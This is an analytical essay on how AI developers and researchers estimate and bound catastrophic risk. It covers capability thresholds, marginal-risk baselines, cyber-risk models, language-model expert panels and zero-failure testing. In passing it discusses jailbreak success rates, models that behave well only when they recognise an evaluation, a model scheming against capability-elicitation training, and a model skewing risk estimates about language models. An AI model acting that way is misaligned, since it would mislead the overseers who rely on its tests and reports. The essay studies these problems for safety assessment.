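The decision in August hardly needed a definition of unacceptable risk, because if OpenAI was wrong about Astra's abilities, it had lost some time and money. By the time it was deciding whether to release the model, OpenAI knew that Astra was dangerous without safeguards and had to judge whether the residual risk was small enough. It had used the capability threshold to decide when to add safeguards, but could not use it to decide whether those safeguards were sufficient.

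The published test results also don't allow anyone to work out the residual risk. If Astra refuses 91.5 percent of jailbreak attempts and the attempts are independent, someone who makes twenty has an 83 percent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.915<sup>20</sup>). In practice the attempts are not independent, Astra has other safeguards besides refusals, and one answer may be of little use to an attacker. The refusal rate shows that Astra is harder to misuse than Sol, but it is compatible with almost any probability of harm.

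When OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, it also had not yet specified how it would respond to Critical thresholds, as the forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* noted at the time. It later published an account of the safeguards Astra needed and declared them sufficient on the same day. A company in that position has a strong commercial reason to set a standard its finished model can meet.

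CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that on 5 November OpenAI released a second model rated Critical, GPT-6 Cyber, to a small group of vetted customers. Both models crossed OpenAI's highest threshold, and the company released them with restrictions.

### Thresholds that depend on a forecast

Anthropic's threshold for AI research is harder to test for than hacking ability. The threshold is AI assistance that doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve, and that pace depends on a company's whole research effort. UA.News reports in *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* that Anthropic warned investors it might soon reach the threshold and admitted it had not always noticed faster progress straight away.

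On 10 November 2026 Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the filing, which bases this claim on what the company expects from future models and its overall progress, not on what it has observed in current models. A day earlier, Anthropic had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one is about a model and the other is about where the research is going. But the main advantage of a capability threshold was that a company could test for it instead of forecasting. Anthropic was probably right to rely on a forecast here, because a company that waited for proof of such fast progress would have little time left to respond.

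Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) also describes likelihoods in words. It calls "unknown severe pervasive misalignment" (roughly, undetected harmful aims that a model has in most situations) "very unlikely" in Anthropic's models. The company supports this with four further claims, two of which call such misalignment "unlikely" and two "somewhat unlikely". Four moderate reasons can justify a strong conclusion if they are independent, but they support it much less if they all rely on the same tests. Readers cannot check whether these four claims justify the conclusion without knowing whether "very unlikely" means 1 in 20 or 1 in 10,000.

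### Marginal risk and its baselines

A comparison can sometimes avoid the need to estimate the unknown quantities. If a model gives attackers no more help than a search engine does, then *u* is zero, and so is the number of extra attacks, whatever *N* and *d* are. Marginal risk, measured here against the search engine, is appealing for this reason. It also fits a company's decision about whether to release a model, because withholding the model cannot remove risk that already existed.

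Koessler and colleagues think marginal risk is usually the better measure when AI worsens an existing danger, such as cyberattacks. They would state the increase in absolute terms, because a 5 percent rise in heart attack deaths is far worse than a 5 percent rise in shark attack deaths.

The result depends on the baseline. Take an invented model that lets an attacker finish a job in six hours:

| Baseline | Time the job takes without the new model | Time the new model saves |
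|---|---|---|
| No AI at all | 10 hours | 4 hours |
| The best competing model | 7 hours | 1 hour |
| The company's previous model | 6.5 hours | 30 minutes |

A company could truthfully report any of these savings. The last two baselines also move every time someone releases a better model, which can hide a large rise in total risk. Suppose the chance of a major attack is 1 percent a year, and companies may release any model that adds no more than 0.1 percentage points to the risk from the models already available. If companies release twenty models a year and each adds the full amount, after two years the chance of an attack will be 5 percent a year, five times what it was, even though every release passed the test.

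The problem gets worse if companies count their competitors' unreleased models as part of the existing risk. Suppose two companies have equally dangerous models, and releasing either one would raise the risk from 1 percent to 3 percent. If each expects the other to go ahead, each can claim that its own release adds nothing. Both then release their models and the risk triples, though neither company has broken its rule. Koessler and colleagues warn against this reasoning, which leads each company to behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

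In April 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to announce any change and to check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, alleges that the third version of the company's policy drops its commitment to slow down or stop on its own when it cannot show that risks are under control, as thezvi reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

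In the standard risk management process that Ziosi and colleagues describe, an organisation first sets its criteria for acceptable risk, then analyses the risk and compares the two. If the baseline moves with the market, competitors can loosen the criteria after a company has set them. Lee and colleagues point out that developers often compare an AI system with a human or automated system that nobody has certified as safe. In that case, showing that the AI system is no worse does not establish that either system is safe.

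Comparisons work better against a fixed, measured baseline. Anthropic aimed to build an internal method for finding jailbreaks that would match the combined results of everyone in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find them. It compared the method with bounties that ran from 20 April to 11 September 2026, and Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records the goal as complete in October. A competitor's next release cannot change what those outsiders found. A company could similarly fix the baseline for marginal risk by always comparing new models with the tools available on a set date, or it could add a limit on total risk.

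### How the frameworks score on risk tolerance

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assesses the published frameworks of twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It scores each company on each criterion, 780 scores in all, and gives a reason for each score.

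Anthropic had the highest overall score, at 34 percent, and Cohere the lowest, at 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. A company that adopted the best practices of all twelve would have scored 54 percent, so much of the shortfall came from companies not doing what a competitor already did. The same company would have scored only 39 percent on risk analysis and evaluation, the part that includes thresholds.

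Every company scored below 25 percent for defining its risk tolerance, the most risk it is willing to accept. Stelling and colleagues looked for a probability and a severity, but mostly found words such as "severe" and "acceptable" with no measurable definition. They also found that several companies measured their risk relative to competitors, and warned that this could weaken standards across the industry.

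The low scores partly reflect the choice of benchmark. A company that uses capability thresholds because it distrusts probabilities will lose marks under criteria that require a probability. The team also scored only whether a company had made a commitment, not whether the commitment was good or the company kept it. Several of the frameworks have changed since. But the team's argument for an explicit tolerance doesn't depend on the scores. A company that chooses its safeguards has already accepted whatever risk is left, and outsiders cannot question that level of risk if the company never states it.

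California's SB 53 now requires large developers to publish their frameworks and allows fines of up to $1m each time a company violates its own. A promise to pause "as appropriate" would be hard to break, so the law may give companies a reason to stay vague.

### Using risk thresholds to set capability thresholds

Koessler and colleagues propose a compromise in which a company first sets a risk threshold, then models how a capability could lead to harm, and then works out the capability level at which the risk would exceed that threshold. The company relies mainly on this capability threshold for day-to-day decisions.

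The estimate of extra attacks can show how this works. Suppose a company will accept at most one extra successful attack per hundred years, or 0.01 a year. It assumes that 100 groups will try to use the model, that one in ten will get past the safeguards, and that defenders will miss one working attack in ten. Then

100 × 1/10 × *u* × 1/10 ≤ 0.01,

so *u* can be at most 0.01. The company should act if the model raises the share of groups able to build a working attack by more than one percentage point. Without safeguards every group gets through, and the limit falls to a tenth of a point. The same calculation therefore links each level of capability to the strength of the safeguards it requires, which was the part missing from OpenAI's Critical level in 2025.

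Capability thresholds still depend on guesses about attackers and defenders. If 200 groups try instead of 100, the limit should be half as high. But the company makes these guesses publicly and in advance, so people can dispute them before a finished model is waiting for release. Koessler and colleagues want risk thresholds to inform capability thresholds but not determine them, because they consider risk estimates too unreliable. A company could even keep a capability threshold that is too lax according to its own estimate, if it has good reason to distrust that estimate. This is sensible while the estimates are poor, but it also lets a company easily ignore a result it does not like.

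Evaluators have taken up the compromise more than companies have. Stelling and colleagues built nearly the same sequence into their criteria, in which a company states its risk tolerance, uses a risk model to derive paired thresholds for capabilities and safeguards, and pauses if the safeguards fall short. None of the twelve companies reached 25 percent on the first step, so none had adopted the compromise in full.

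The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, requires companies that sign it to define tiers for each systemic risk. The tiers must be measurable and based on capabilities, though a company may add estimates of risk. At least one tier must lie above what the model can currently do. The company must explain how it uses the tiers, with a safety margin, to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and it may not simply go ahead if the risk is unacceptable. The company sets the acceptable level of risk itself but must justify it. The code also calls for "state of the art" risk modelling, but Jackson and colleagues observe that it does not define the term and that experts have not agreed on what it means.

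The capability limits that OpenAI wants every company to observe would need a shared measure. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, from 30 November 2026, suggests perplexity, alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A model that typically gives the correct next word a probability of 1 in 8 has a perplexity of 8. Every company could calculate it on the same text, which would remove some of the arguments about whose tests to trust. But perplexity is a less direct measure of dangerous ability than a hacking test. Two models with the same perplexity could differ greatly in their ability to break into a bank, because one had much more training in writing exploits.

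## The case that the probabilities cannot be known well enough

Koessler and colleagues distrust risk estimates but would still use them. Other critics want governments to disregard some of these estimates altogether.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that figures for "p(doom)", the probability that AI will cause human extinction, "launder vague intuitions and fears". Probabilities usually come from a tested method, so people trust a guess of 10 percent more than the same guess in words. They reissued the essay in October 2026 with a new preface, in which they say that today's estimates are no more rigorous than those of 2024.

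Narayanan and Kapoor consider three ways a forecaster could justify a probability to a sceptic. The first is to use past cases. An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, who form a reference class. Choosing a different class might change the estimate by 20 percent, which an insurer can tolerate. For extinction caused by AI, forecasters have suggested extinct animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these helps predict whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it, which are the main uncertainties.

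Another way to estimate a probability is to use a theory. Astronomers can estimate the chance of a catastrophic asteroid impact because they understand how asteroids move and have records of earlier impacts. No comparable theory predicts how AI and human societies will develop together.

That leaves the forecaster's own judgement. A good record would be a reason to trust it, but a record is weak evidence of accuracy on very small probabilities. Suppose one forecaster gives each of 1,000 unlikely events a 1 in 1,000 chance, and another gives each of them 1 in 10,000. Even if the first forecaster is right and the events are independent, there is a 37 percent chance that none of them happens. So a thousand resolved questions might not be enough to tell which forecaster to believe, even though their figures differ by a factor of ten.

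The argument is also about political legitimacy. A government that restricts the release of open models (models that anyone can download and run) disadvantages people who would have used them. Narayanan and Kapoor think the government owes those people an explanation, and that a state should not limit freedom based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A forecast that the forecaster could not explain would fail this test, even if the forecaster had an excellent record.

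They limit the argument in two ways. In the new preface, they support quantitative forecasting in general, and Narayanan advises a panel of AI experts run by the Forecasting Research Institute. In the original essay, they also accept that forecasts of extinction may help companies with private decisions. The argument therefore doesn't apply to a developer that uses a probability to decide whether to release its own model, at least until a regulator relies on the same figure.

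### From extinction to a $1bn loss

Most safety claims concern losses far smaller than extinction. A November 2026 essay in the Breakthrough Journal argues that the whole debate should focus on such losses. Its two authors have long criticised predictions of environmental catastrophe, and they disclaim any expertise in AI. They cite, for example, a 2025 RAND study that ruled out extinction by nuclear war because there are too few warheads, although such a war could kill hundreds of millions of people. In their experience, new risks usually resemble old ones more than people admit. They want people to examine how each catastrophe would happen, and to check the assumptions and mathematics behind precise-looking figures.

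If that is true of AI, past losses are some guide to future ones. One example is the claim that an AI system has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a cyberattack that costs more than $1bn within a year. Police forces, government agencies and security companies keep records of cyberattacks, so there is a reference class. There is also a little theory, since an attack consists of steps and usually fails if one of them fails. But no long record shows how much more often attackers succeed with the help of a new model.

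The records have gaps too. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that cybercrime does hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. An extra $1bn, spread over thousands of small frauds, would raise that total by less than 1 percent, and probably nobody would notice. A single attack that cost $1bn would be obvious, but investigators would still have to find out whether it would have done as much damage without AI. Jackson and colleagues, writing after a workshop with 22 experts, report that the standard databases of software flaws do not usually record what AI contributed. They add that as more attackers use AI, it will become harder to measure what attackers could do without it.

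Researchers have nevertheless produced estimates for losses of this size. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, studies programs that spread from one computer to another and destroy data. It combines historical cases, a simple risk model and a pilot survey of cybersecurity experts and forecasters. The survey asked how likely it was that at least one worm attack would cause $10bn or more of damage in 2026. When respondents assumed that AI had widely enabled moderately skilled attackers to write elite exploits, the median answer roughly tripled and the median estimate of total yearly damage rose two- to fivefold.

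This forecast has a loss, a probability and a period. It is much easier to check than a forecast of extinction, but still hard. Nobody can score the higher figure unless the capability becomes widely available, and then a single year gives only one result. A ratio without a starting figure also cannot show whether the risk is within a fixed limit.

### How a scenario becomes a probability

Murray, who works at the non-profit organisation SaferAI, and his colleagues there and elsewhere built nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks. Their method shows where each part of such a probability comes from:

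1. They choose a scenario by combining a type of attacker, a type of target and a method. In one scenario, criminals with skills between those of amateurs and those of the best state hackers attack small companies with ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays.
2. They split the yearly loss into four factors: the number of attackers, the number of attempts each attacker makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success.
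3. They split the chance of success into steps, using a public catalogue of attackers' tactics called MITRE ATT&CK.
4. They estimate every factor for a world without useful AI, mostly from past incidents, and an outside expert reviews the figures.
5. They ask experts how each factor would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve a particular test task.
6. They combine the answers in a simulation.

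An attack succeeds only if every required step succeeds, so its probability is a product. For three steps,

*P*(success) = *P*(step 1) × *P*(step 2, given step 1) × *P*(step 3, given steps 1 and 2).

These invented figures show how the factors combine:

| Factor | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 20 | 25 |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 50 | 60 |
| Chance of getting into the network | 0.2 | 0.3 |
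| Chance of then spreading through it | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Chance of then locking the files | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Damage per success | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Expected loss per year | $12m | $37.8m |

The expected loss triples even though no factor rises by more than half. Errors multiply in the same way, so if the experts' estimate for each of the five changed factors was 25 percent too high, the result would be about three times too high.

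For each factor, the experts provide a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies between those two values. Murray and colleagues turn these answers into a probability distribution for each factor. A computer then repeatedly draws one value from every distribution and calculates the loss, a technique called Monte Carlo simulation. The spread of the results shows how uncertain the experts are about the total loss. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025), a companion paper, recommends the technique as a way to compensate for scarce data, although it adds no data.

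The simulation also has to allow for factors that rise and fall together. Suppose an AI system is either good at all three steps of an attack, with a 90 percent chance of success at each, or bad at all three, with a 10 percent chance. If the two cases are equally likely, each step has an average chance of 50 percent. Multiplying the averages gives 12.5 percent for the whole attack, but the correct figure is 36.5 percent. Jackson and colleagues report that most current models assume the factors are independent, partly because ten factors have 45 pairs to consider. Murray and colleagues reduce the problem by asking experts how likely each step is to succeed if the previous one did, and by using only one expert's answers in each run of the simulation.

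Their models produce an expected yearly loss. A claim about exceeding $1bn needs one more calculation, because an expected loss does not show how likely a very large loss is. Suppose that five groups each attempt two major attacks a year on power or water systems, that 1 attempt in 500 succeeds, and that 1 success in 20 costs more than $1bn. The average number of such attacks per year is

λ = 5 × 2 × 1/500 × 1/20 = 0.001.

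If attacks occur independently, the probability of at least one in a year is 1 − e<sup>−λ</sup>, which is also about 1 in 1,000. The calculation is easy, but the result is roughly proportional to each of the four inputs. If there are fifty groups instead of five, the probability is about 1 in 100.

### What nine experts and a language model estimated

Murray and colleagues asked 43 cybersecurity experts to estimate the factors for the ransomware scenario, and nine agreed. The researchers used a version of the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates separately, discuss their reasons, and then revise their estimates. The questions were about hypothetical AI systems. Each question described the hardest task that the AI could solve in either Cybench, a set of tests drawn from hacking competitions, or BountyBench, a set drawn from flaws that companies had paid outsiders to find.

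The experts agreed fairly well about the chance of success at each step of the attack. They disagreed much more about the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage, and this disagreement grew as the hypothetical AI became more capable. Scale may explain part of the difference in agreement, since a probability cannot exceed 1 but the number of attackers can. The growing disagreement is still a problem for safety claims, because people most need good estimates for the most capable systems.

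One expert's figure for a factor with AI was a third of the figure without AI, and another expert gave the same answers for every task. Murray and colleagues checked whether each expert gave wider ranges when their answers were further from the group average, as they should if they take their colleagues' views seriously. The correlation averaged 0.38 and ranged from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another.

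For the other eight scenarios, Murray and colleagues took the estimates from a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which they instructed to answer as five different experts. A human expert then checked for implausible values. In the ransomware scenario, where human and model estimates could be compared directly, the model's probabilities were on average within 6 percent of the human ones, but its quantity estimates were up to 70 percent lower. When the estimates were multiplied together, the increase in total risk based on the human estimates was in some cases more than ten times the increase based on the model's. The model also sometimes gave a lower risk for a more capable AI, even though the prompt had said that this AI could also solve all the easier tasks.

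According to the nine models, the best AI systems of late 2025 raised the risk in seven of the scenarios. The direction is believable, but there is little reason to trust the amounts, because the only scenario with two sets of estimates had a tenfold gap between them. Murray and colleagues recommend against using the exact numbers for decisions yet.

### Bayesian networks and bands of probability

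Murray and colleagues represent each attack as a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked variables in which the probability of each depends on the ones that lead to it. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes using such networks more broadly, to monitor how close AI is to a risk threshold. Its case study is phishing (tricking people with false messages).

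A very small network could have two variables, the quality of a phishing message and whether the victim falls for it. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that an AI system writes at an expert level. Victims fall for 8 percent of expert messages and 2 percent of others, so the overall rate is

0.3 × 0.08 + 0.7 × 0.02 = 3.8 percent.

If new tests raise the chance of expert quality to 90 percent, the rate becomes 7.4 percent. In a larger network, software similarly updates every variable that depends on the new result.

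The inputs are test results, past incidents, research and expert opinion. Jackson, Raman and colleagues suggest treating an expert's opinion as a small set of imaginary data, with more weight if the expert is more confident. For example, an expert might think that 10 percent of messages will succeed, and her opinion might count as 20 cases. If 30 out of 100 messages then succeed in a trial, the combined estimate is (2 + 30)/(20 + 100), or about 27 percent. If her opinion had counted as 1,000 cases, the estimate would have been about 12 percent. When data are scarce, the weight can matter more than the data, and the weight comes from the expert's own confidence, which varied widely in the ransomware study.

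The network can show how the probability of an outcome changes with each new result, but the paper does not propose a threshold. The network can also require many probabilities, since a variable that depends on five others, each with three possible states, needs 243 separate sets of them. Standard networks cannot contain loops, which makes it hard to represent attackers and defenders reacting to each other.

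Engineers in nuclear power and spaceflight have long used a similar approach, probabilistic risk assessment. They list the ways in which a plant can fail, find the failure rate of each pump and valve, and combine the rates. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, explain that this method does not carry over easily to AI because nobody can divide a neural network into parts with known failure rates, and an AI system may find ways to fail that its designers did not list. They compare such a system to a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running.

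Assessors therefore give bands, such as "between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100", instead of exact probabilities. They work through a system's capabilities, knowledge, tools and access, and the parts of society it could affect. They then trace a path from each hazard to the harm, choose one band for the harm's likelihood and another for its severity, and record their evidence and assumptions. A workbook combines the results into a report card.

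Bands represent uncertainty better than exact figures, but they widen quickly when multiplied. If three steps each have a probability between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10, the probability of all three lies between 1 in a million and 1 in 1,000. Neither a developer nor a critic could use this range to show whether the risk is below a required limit of 1 in 10,000.

Jackson and colleagues' workshop paper compares SaferAI's scenarios with the broader Bayesian networks. The scenarios give more detail about how a particular attack proceeds, while the networks include defences and other causes across a whole system. The paper concludes that the field needs several models, because identifying the best safeguard and deciding whether a threshold has been crossed are different tasks. Developers of all three methods helped write the paper, so it is not an independent assessment, but it discusses the methods'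 weaknesses openly.

Two of these weaknesses are especially serious for a safety claim. First, the models are incomplete. A model of nine scenarios leaves out every other way AI could cause a loss, so workshop participants thought many current methods may in effect give only a lower bound on the total risk. A claim that a risk is at most 1 in 10,000 needs an upper bound. Second, the models are hard to validate. An insurer can compare a flood model with records of floods, but the catastrophes in these models have not happened, and people build the models to prevent them.

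### Language models as experts

*Scalable Delphi* (2026) estimates that a three-round Delphi study with human experts takes three to four months, and that each expert may charge several hundred dollars an hour. Language models could answer the same questions in minutes, and researchers could repeat the study whenever a new AI system appeared.

In their 2025 paper on confidence in safety cases, Barrett and colleagues used 50 copies of a small OpenAI model, GPT-4o-mini, to estimate probabilities. They gave the copies 40 different roles, such as economist or futurist. Each copy gave a probability, received a summary of the others' answers and answered again, for up to five rounds, or until the standard deviation of the answers fell below 10 percentage points. The final figure was an average that gave more weight to copies whose answers changed less between rounds.

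The panel was validated on 100 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a public forecasting site. All the questions had appeared after 1 December 2023, and the model's knowledge ended in October 2023. A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, about 30 percent of the events she considers 30 percent likely happen. The panel was better calibrated on these questions than the Metaculus forecasters, which is surprising because the human forecasters had more recent information.

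But good calibration doesn't show that the panel can tell likely events from unlikely ones. If 40 of the 100 events happened, someone who answered "40 percent" every time would be perfectly calibrated without distinguishing any event from another. The panel also avoided extreme probabilities. Avoiding them may help on ordinary forecasting questions, but a safety claim may depend on whether the probability of a loss is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000, and a hundred questions are too few to test that.

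Barrett and colleagues then asked the panel about eight defeaters (reasons for doubt) in the cyber template. The panel estimated the probability that each doubt was justified, not the probability of a loss. Seven of the estimates fell between 62 and 73 percent, including those for serious attacks staying undisclosed (69 percent) and developers having reasons not to shut a system down (67 percent). The panel gave 19 percent to the eighth, that a model would scheme to get around the training that testers use to bring out its abilities.

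Ten repetitions of the process gave similar answers, with standard deviations of 4 to 7 percentage points. Barrett and colleagues count this consistency as an advantage. It makes the figures reproducible but does not make them accurate, because all the "experts" were the same model with the same training data. If that model overestimates the chance of undisclosed attacks, fifty copies of it probably will too.

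*Scalable Delphi* describes a better kind of test, which compares language models' estimates with verifiable results from Cybench, BountyBench and a third set of hacking tests, and with two studies of human experts. Success on such tests would be a stronger reason to trust a language model's estimate of what an AI system can do than its estimate of how many criminals will use that system next year.

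Jackson and colleagues also worry about circularity. If a language model estimates the risk from language models, it may make the same errors as the system under assessment. A more capable model might recognise what the estimates are for and skew them.

### What tests without a failure can show

A developer might hope to avoid expert opinion by testing the system until the evidence is overwhelming. There is a simple formula for how many tests this takes. If the probability of failure in each trial is *p*, the chance of *n* independent trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of *p* at which such a clean record would have only a 5 percent chance:

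(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

After 300 trials without a failure, the developer can put the probability of failure at no more than about 1 in 100. To support a claim of 1 in 10,000, she needs about 30,000 trials without a failure. If there is one failure, she needs about 47,000 trials.

A trial also has to match the claim. The target for the fictional RobotCorp was a 1 in 10,000 chance of unacceptable harm over three months, so one trial is three months of use. RobotCorp would need 7,500 years to complete 30,000 trials, or 30,000 similar companies would have to use the agent for three months. Testing single tasks does not help much. If the agent does a million tasks in three months, the chance of unacceptable harm from each one has to be at most about 1 in 10 billion. Showing that would take 30 billion trials without unacceptable harm.

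Even a developer who could afford that many tests would have trouble meeting the conditions behind the formula:

- The trials have to be independent. If testers produce 30,000 prompts by changing a few words in 100 basic ones, they may have little more evidence than 100 trials would give, and the bound is then close to 3 percent.
- They have to be representative of real use. Criminals do not choose their requests at random. They look for the few that work, and then share them.
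- The system has to stay the same. A new version, a new tool or a change to the safeguards can make earlier trials irrelevant.
- The model has to behave as it would outside the test. Some workshop participants worried about models that recognise an evaluation, and a model that behaves well only when it recognises one could pass any number of trials.
- Testers have to be able to see a failure. A flaw that an agent hides in a robot's software may hurt nobody for years.

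A small gap in test coverage can matter more than the number of trials. Suppose 1 percent of real use is unlike anything in the tests, and the chance of failure there could be as high as 10 percent. That 1 percent could add 1 in 1,000 to the overall probability of failure, which is ten times the limit in a claim of 1 in 10,000. More tests of the other 99 percent would not reduce this added risk.

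Dividing the problem into parts can greatly reduce the amount of testing needed. If harm requires two safeguards to fail, and each fails at most once in 100 trials, the chance that both fail is at most 1 in 10,000, provided they fail independently. The developer then needs about 300 trials of each safeguard without a failure, instead of 30,000 of the whole system, although her confidence that both bounds hold falls to about 90 percent. But the failures may not be independent, as with RobotCorp's checks and physical limits. If the second safeguard fails in half the cases that get past the first, the chance that both fail could be as high as 1 in 200.

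### What rough estimates are good for

The modellers know most of these objections, and they defend rough estimates on other grounds. Murray and colleagues argue that specific figures let experts find exactly where they disagree. In *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one of the modellers explains that asking experts only for a final figure would hide their reasons. Two experts whose totals differ by a factor of ten might find that they agree about every step of an attack and disagree only about the number of attackers, so they would know to investigate that number.

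This partly meets Narayanan and Kapoor's demand for an explanation. A minister could explain a risk model to the public step by step, which nobody can do with a bare p(doom) of 10 percent. But some of the steps rest on the opinions of a few experts. The same modeller says the main limitation of the current approach is probably its reliance on just two sets of hacking tests, and does not think much can be learned about the potential impact of Claude Mythos Preview, a recent Anthropic model, from its scores.

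Another defence is that estimates can rank safeguards even when the totals are wrong. Take two invented models of the same risk:

| Measure | Yearly loss in model A | Yearly loss in model B |
|---|---|---|
| No new safeguard | $40m | $400m |
| Vetting customers | $20m | $150m |
| Faster software repairs | $30m | $320m |

The two models' totals differ by a factor of ten, but under either model, a company that can afford only one safeguard should choose customer vetting. Jackson and colleagues consider this kind of agreement more useful for some decisions than accurate totals. The agreement is reassuring only if the models make different assumptions, because two models that omit the same type of attack can agree and both be wrong.

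The ranking does not help a regulator who wants to know whether the yearly loss will stay below $100m. In model A the loss stays below that limit without any new safeguard, but in model B it exceeds the limit even after the company vets its customers. The sceptics' objection is therefore strong against using these models to show that a risk is below a limit, but much weaker against using them to choose between safeguards.

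Researchers can narrow the uncertainty by checking one part of a risk model at a time. Jackson and colleagues suggest controlled trials in which novices attempt a hacking task with or without an AI system. The results could replace an expert's guess about one step of an attack, but not a guess about how many people will attempt the attack.

The further an estimate is below the limit, the more uncertain it can be and still support the claim. Suppose a developer must show that the chance of a $1bn loss within a year is below 1 in 10,000, and reviewers think her estimate could be wrong by a factor of 100. An estimate of 1 in 10 million would be low enough, because the true chance would still be at most 1 in 100,000. But if she estimated 1 in 20,000, the true chance could be as high as 1 in 200, which is well above the limit. The factor of 100 is itself a judgement. The two sets of estimates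 in the ransomware study differed tenfold, but both could be further than that from the truth.

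## The case for agreeing on terms first

Two analysts estimate the yearly loss from AI-assisted ransomware. One counts only the ransoms and arrives at $200m, while the other also counts weeks of lost business and arrives at $2bn. The gap is tenfold, like the one between the two sets of estimates in the ransomware study, but here it comes from what each analyst counted. More data about attackers would not close it. The analysts have to agree on what counts as a loss, and they may then find that they agree about everything else.

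People who want to settle the vocabulary first think that in many disputes about AI risk, the parties use the same terms for different things. A probability is always the probability of some event. If a developer and a regulator have different events in mind, a precise number can make matters worse, because each will think the other has accepted the number with the same meaning.

### Common words with specialist meanings

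The European Commission already uses "unacceptable risk" for practices that the EU's AI Act bans, such as some kinds of social scoring and most emotion recognition at work. The Act lists these practices, so nobody has to estimate a probability to apply the term. Helping with cyberattacks is not on the list, so a lawyer who read the cyber template's top-level claim in this sense could find it true of any model, however dangerous.

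Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025) use the same phrase in *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, where they want developers to show that each military system "will achieve its intended outcomes without introducing unacceptable risks". Their definition of harm includes undesirable effects on a mission, so a drone that turns back too readily could pose an unacceptable risk without endangering anyone. They took their definition of a mishap from an American military safety standard but replaced its list of harms with this broader one, so the drone's early return is a mishap under their framework but not under the standard.

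In aircraft certification, a "catastrophic" failure would kill several people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), which Barrett also led, New York's RAISE Act uses the word only for incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or severe injuries, or over $1bn of damage. The crash of a full nineteen-seat plane is catastrophic to an aviation engineer but would fall below the Act's threshold.

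People use "safety" to mean different properties, as well as different degrees of the same property. System safety engineers treat it as a property of a whole system in its surroundings. Many alignment researchers use it mainly to mean that a model pursues the aims its developers intended. A system can be unsafe in the first sense even if its model is safe in the second, as when a coding agent with the intended aims makes a mistake that causes a robot to crush someone. The reverse may also be true if a model with terrible aims runs on a computer with no connections and nobody acts on its output.

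Kapusta and colleagues define a hazard as a condition that can lead to harm, such as an agent's permission to change a robot's speed limit. In some chatbot tests, "hazard" means a type of harmful answer, such as advice on building weapons. Two teams using these different definitions might have no entries in common on their lists of hazards.

"Control" has at least four meanings. A security control is a protective measure, such as a password rule. AI control is the study of how to use a model safely even if it tries to cause harm. "Loss of control" usually means that people can no longer correct or stop AI systems. In car safety, controllability is the ability of the driver or others to avoid harm once something has gone wrong. Google DeepMind presented its safety case as an inability argument, but Barrett and colleagues concluded that it was a control argument because it depended on Google's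 oversight. A customer who relied on the "inability" label would expect the argument to hold for the model alone.

Kapusta and colleagues describe how such gaps could leave a fault undetected. In their example, one team tests a robot's software for familiar security flaws, and a safety board checks that its mechanical parts are reliable. Both groups find the robot acceptable, but neither checks whether an attacker could alter the robot's camera input and make it move dangerously. Kapusta and colleagues partly blame the groups' separate vocabularies, since one uses "threats" and "exploits" and the other uses "hazards" and "mishaps". But the groups also have separate procedures and approvals, which a shared glossary would not change.

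### One Chinese word for safety and security

Chinese uses the same word, *anquan*, for both safety and security. Zhao (2026), in *此安全非彼安全*, a proposal addressed to Chinese engineers, argues that the shared word hides differences in method between the two fields. Zhao borrows a rough distinction from Bloomfield and Rushby, in which safety concerns the harm a system does to its environment and security concerns the harm the environment does to the system. Safety engineers therefore study failures and accidents, while security engineers study attackers.

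The British government founded the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025 to emphasise national security and crime. The Chinese word *anquan* can mean either "safety" or "security", so a translator who used it for both would give the institute the same name before and after the change.

Zhao's main example is a safety case for a self-driving car. The developer claims to have reduced the risk in every hazardous scenario it has identified. But an attacker might get past the signature check on software updates and change how the car interprets its sensor data. This security threat is also a defeater for the safety claim. If the review documents call everything an *anquan* problem, reviewers may ask only whether the list of hazards is complete, and never ask for evidence about the signature check.

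Zhao proposes keeping *anquan* for safety and using *anbao*, a word from diplomacy and public protection, for security. Laws and standards would keep their official titles, and authors would add a note where the distinction matters.

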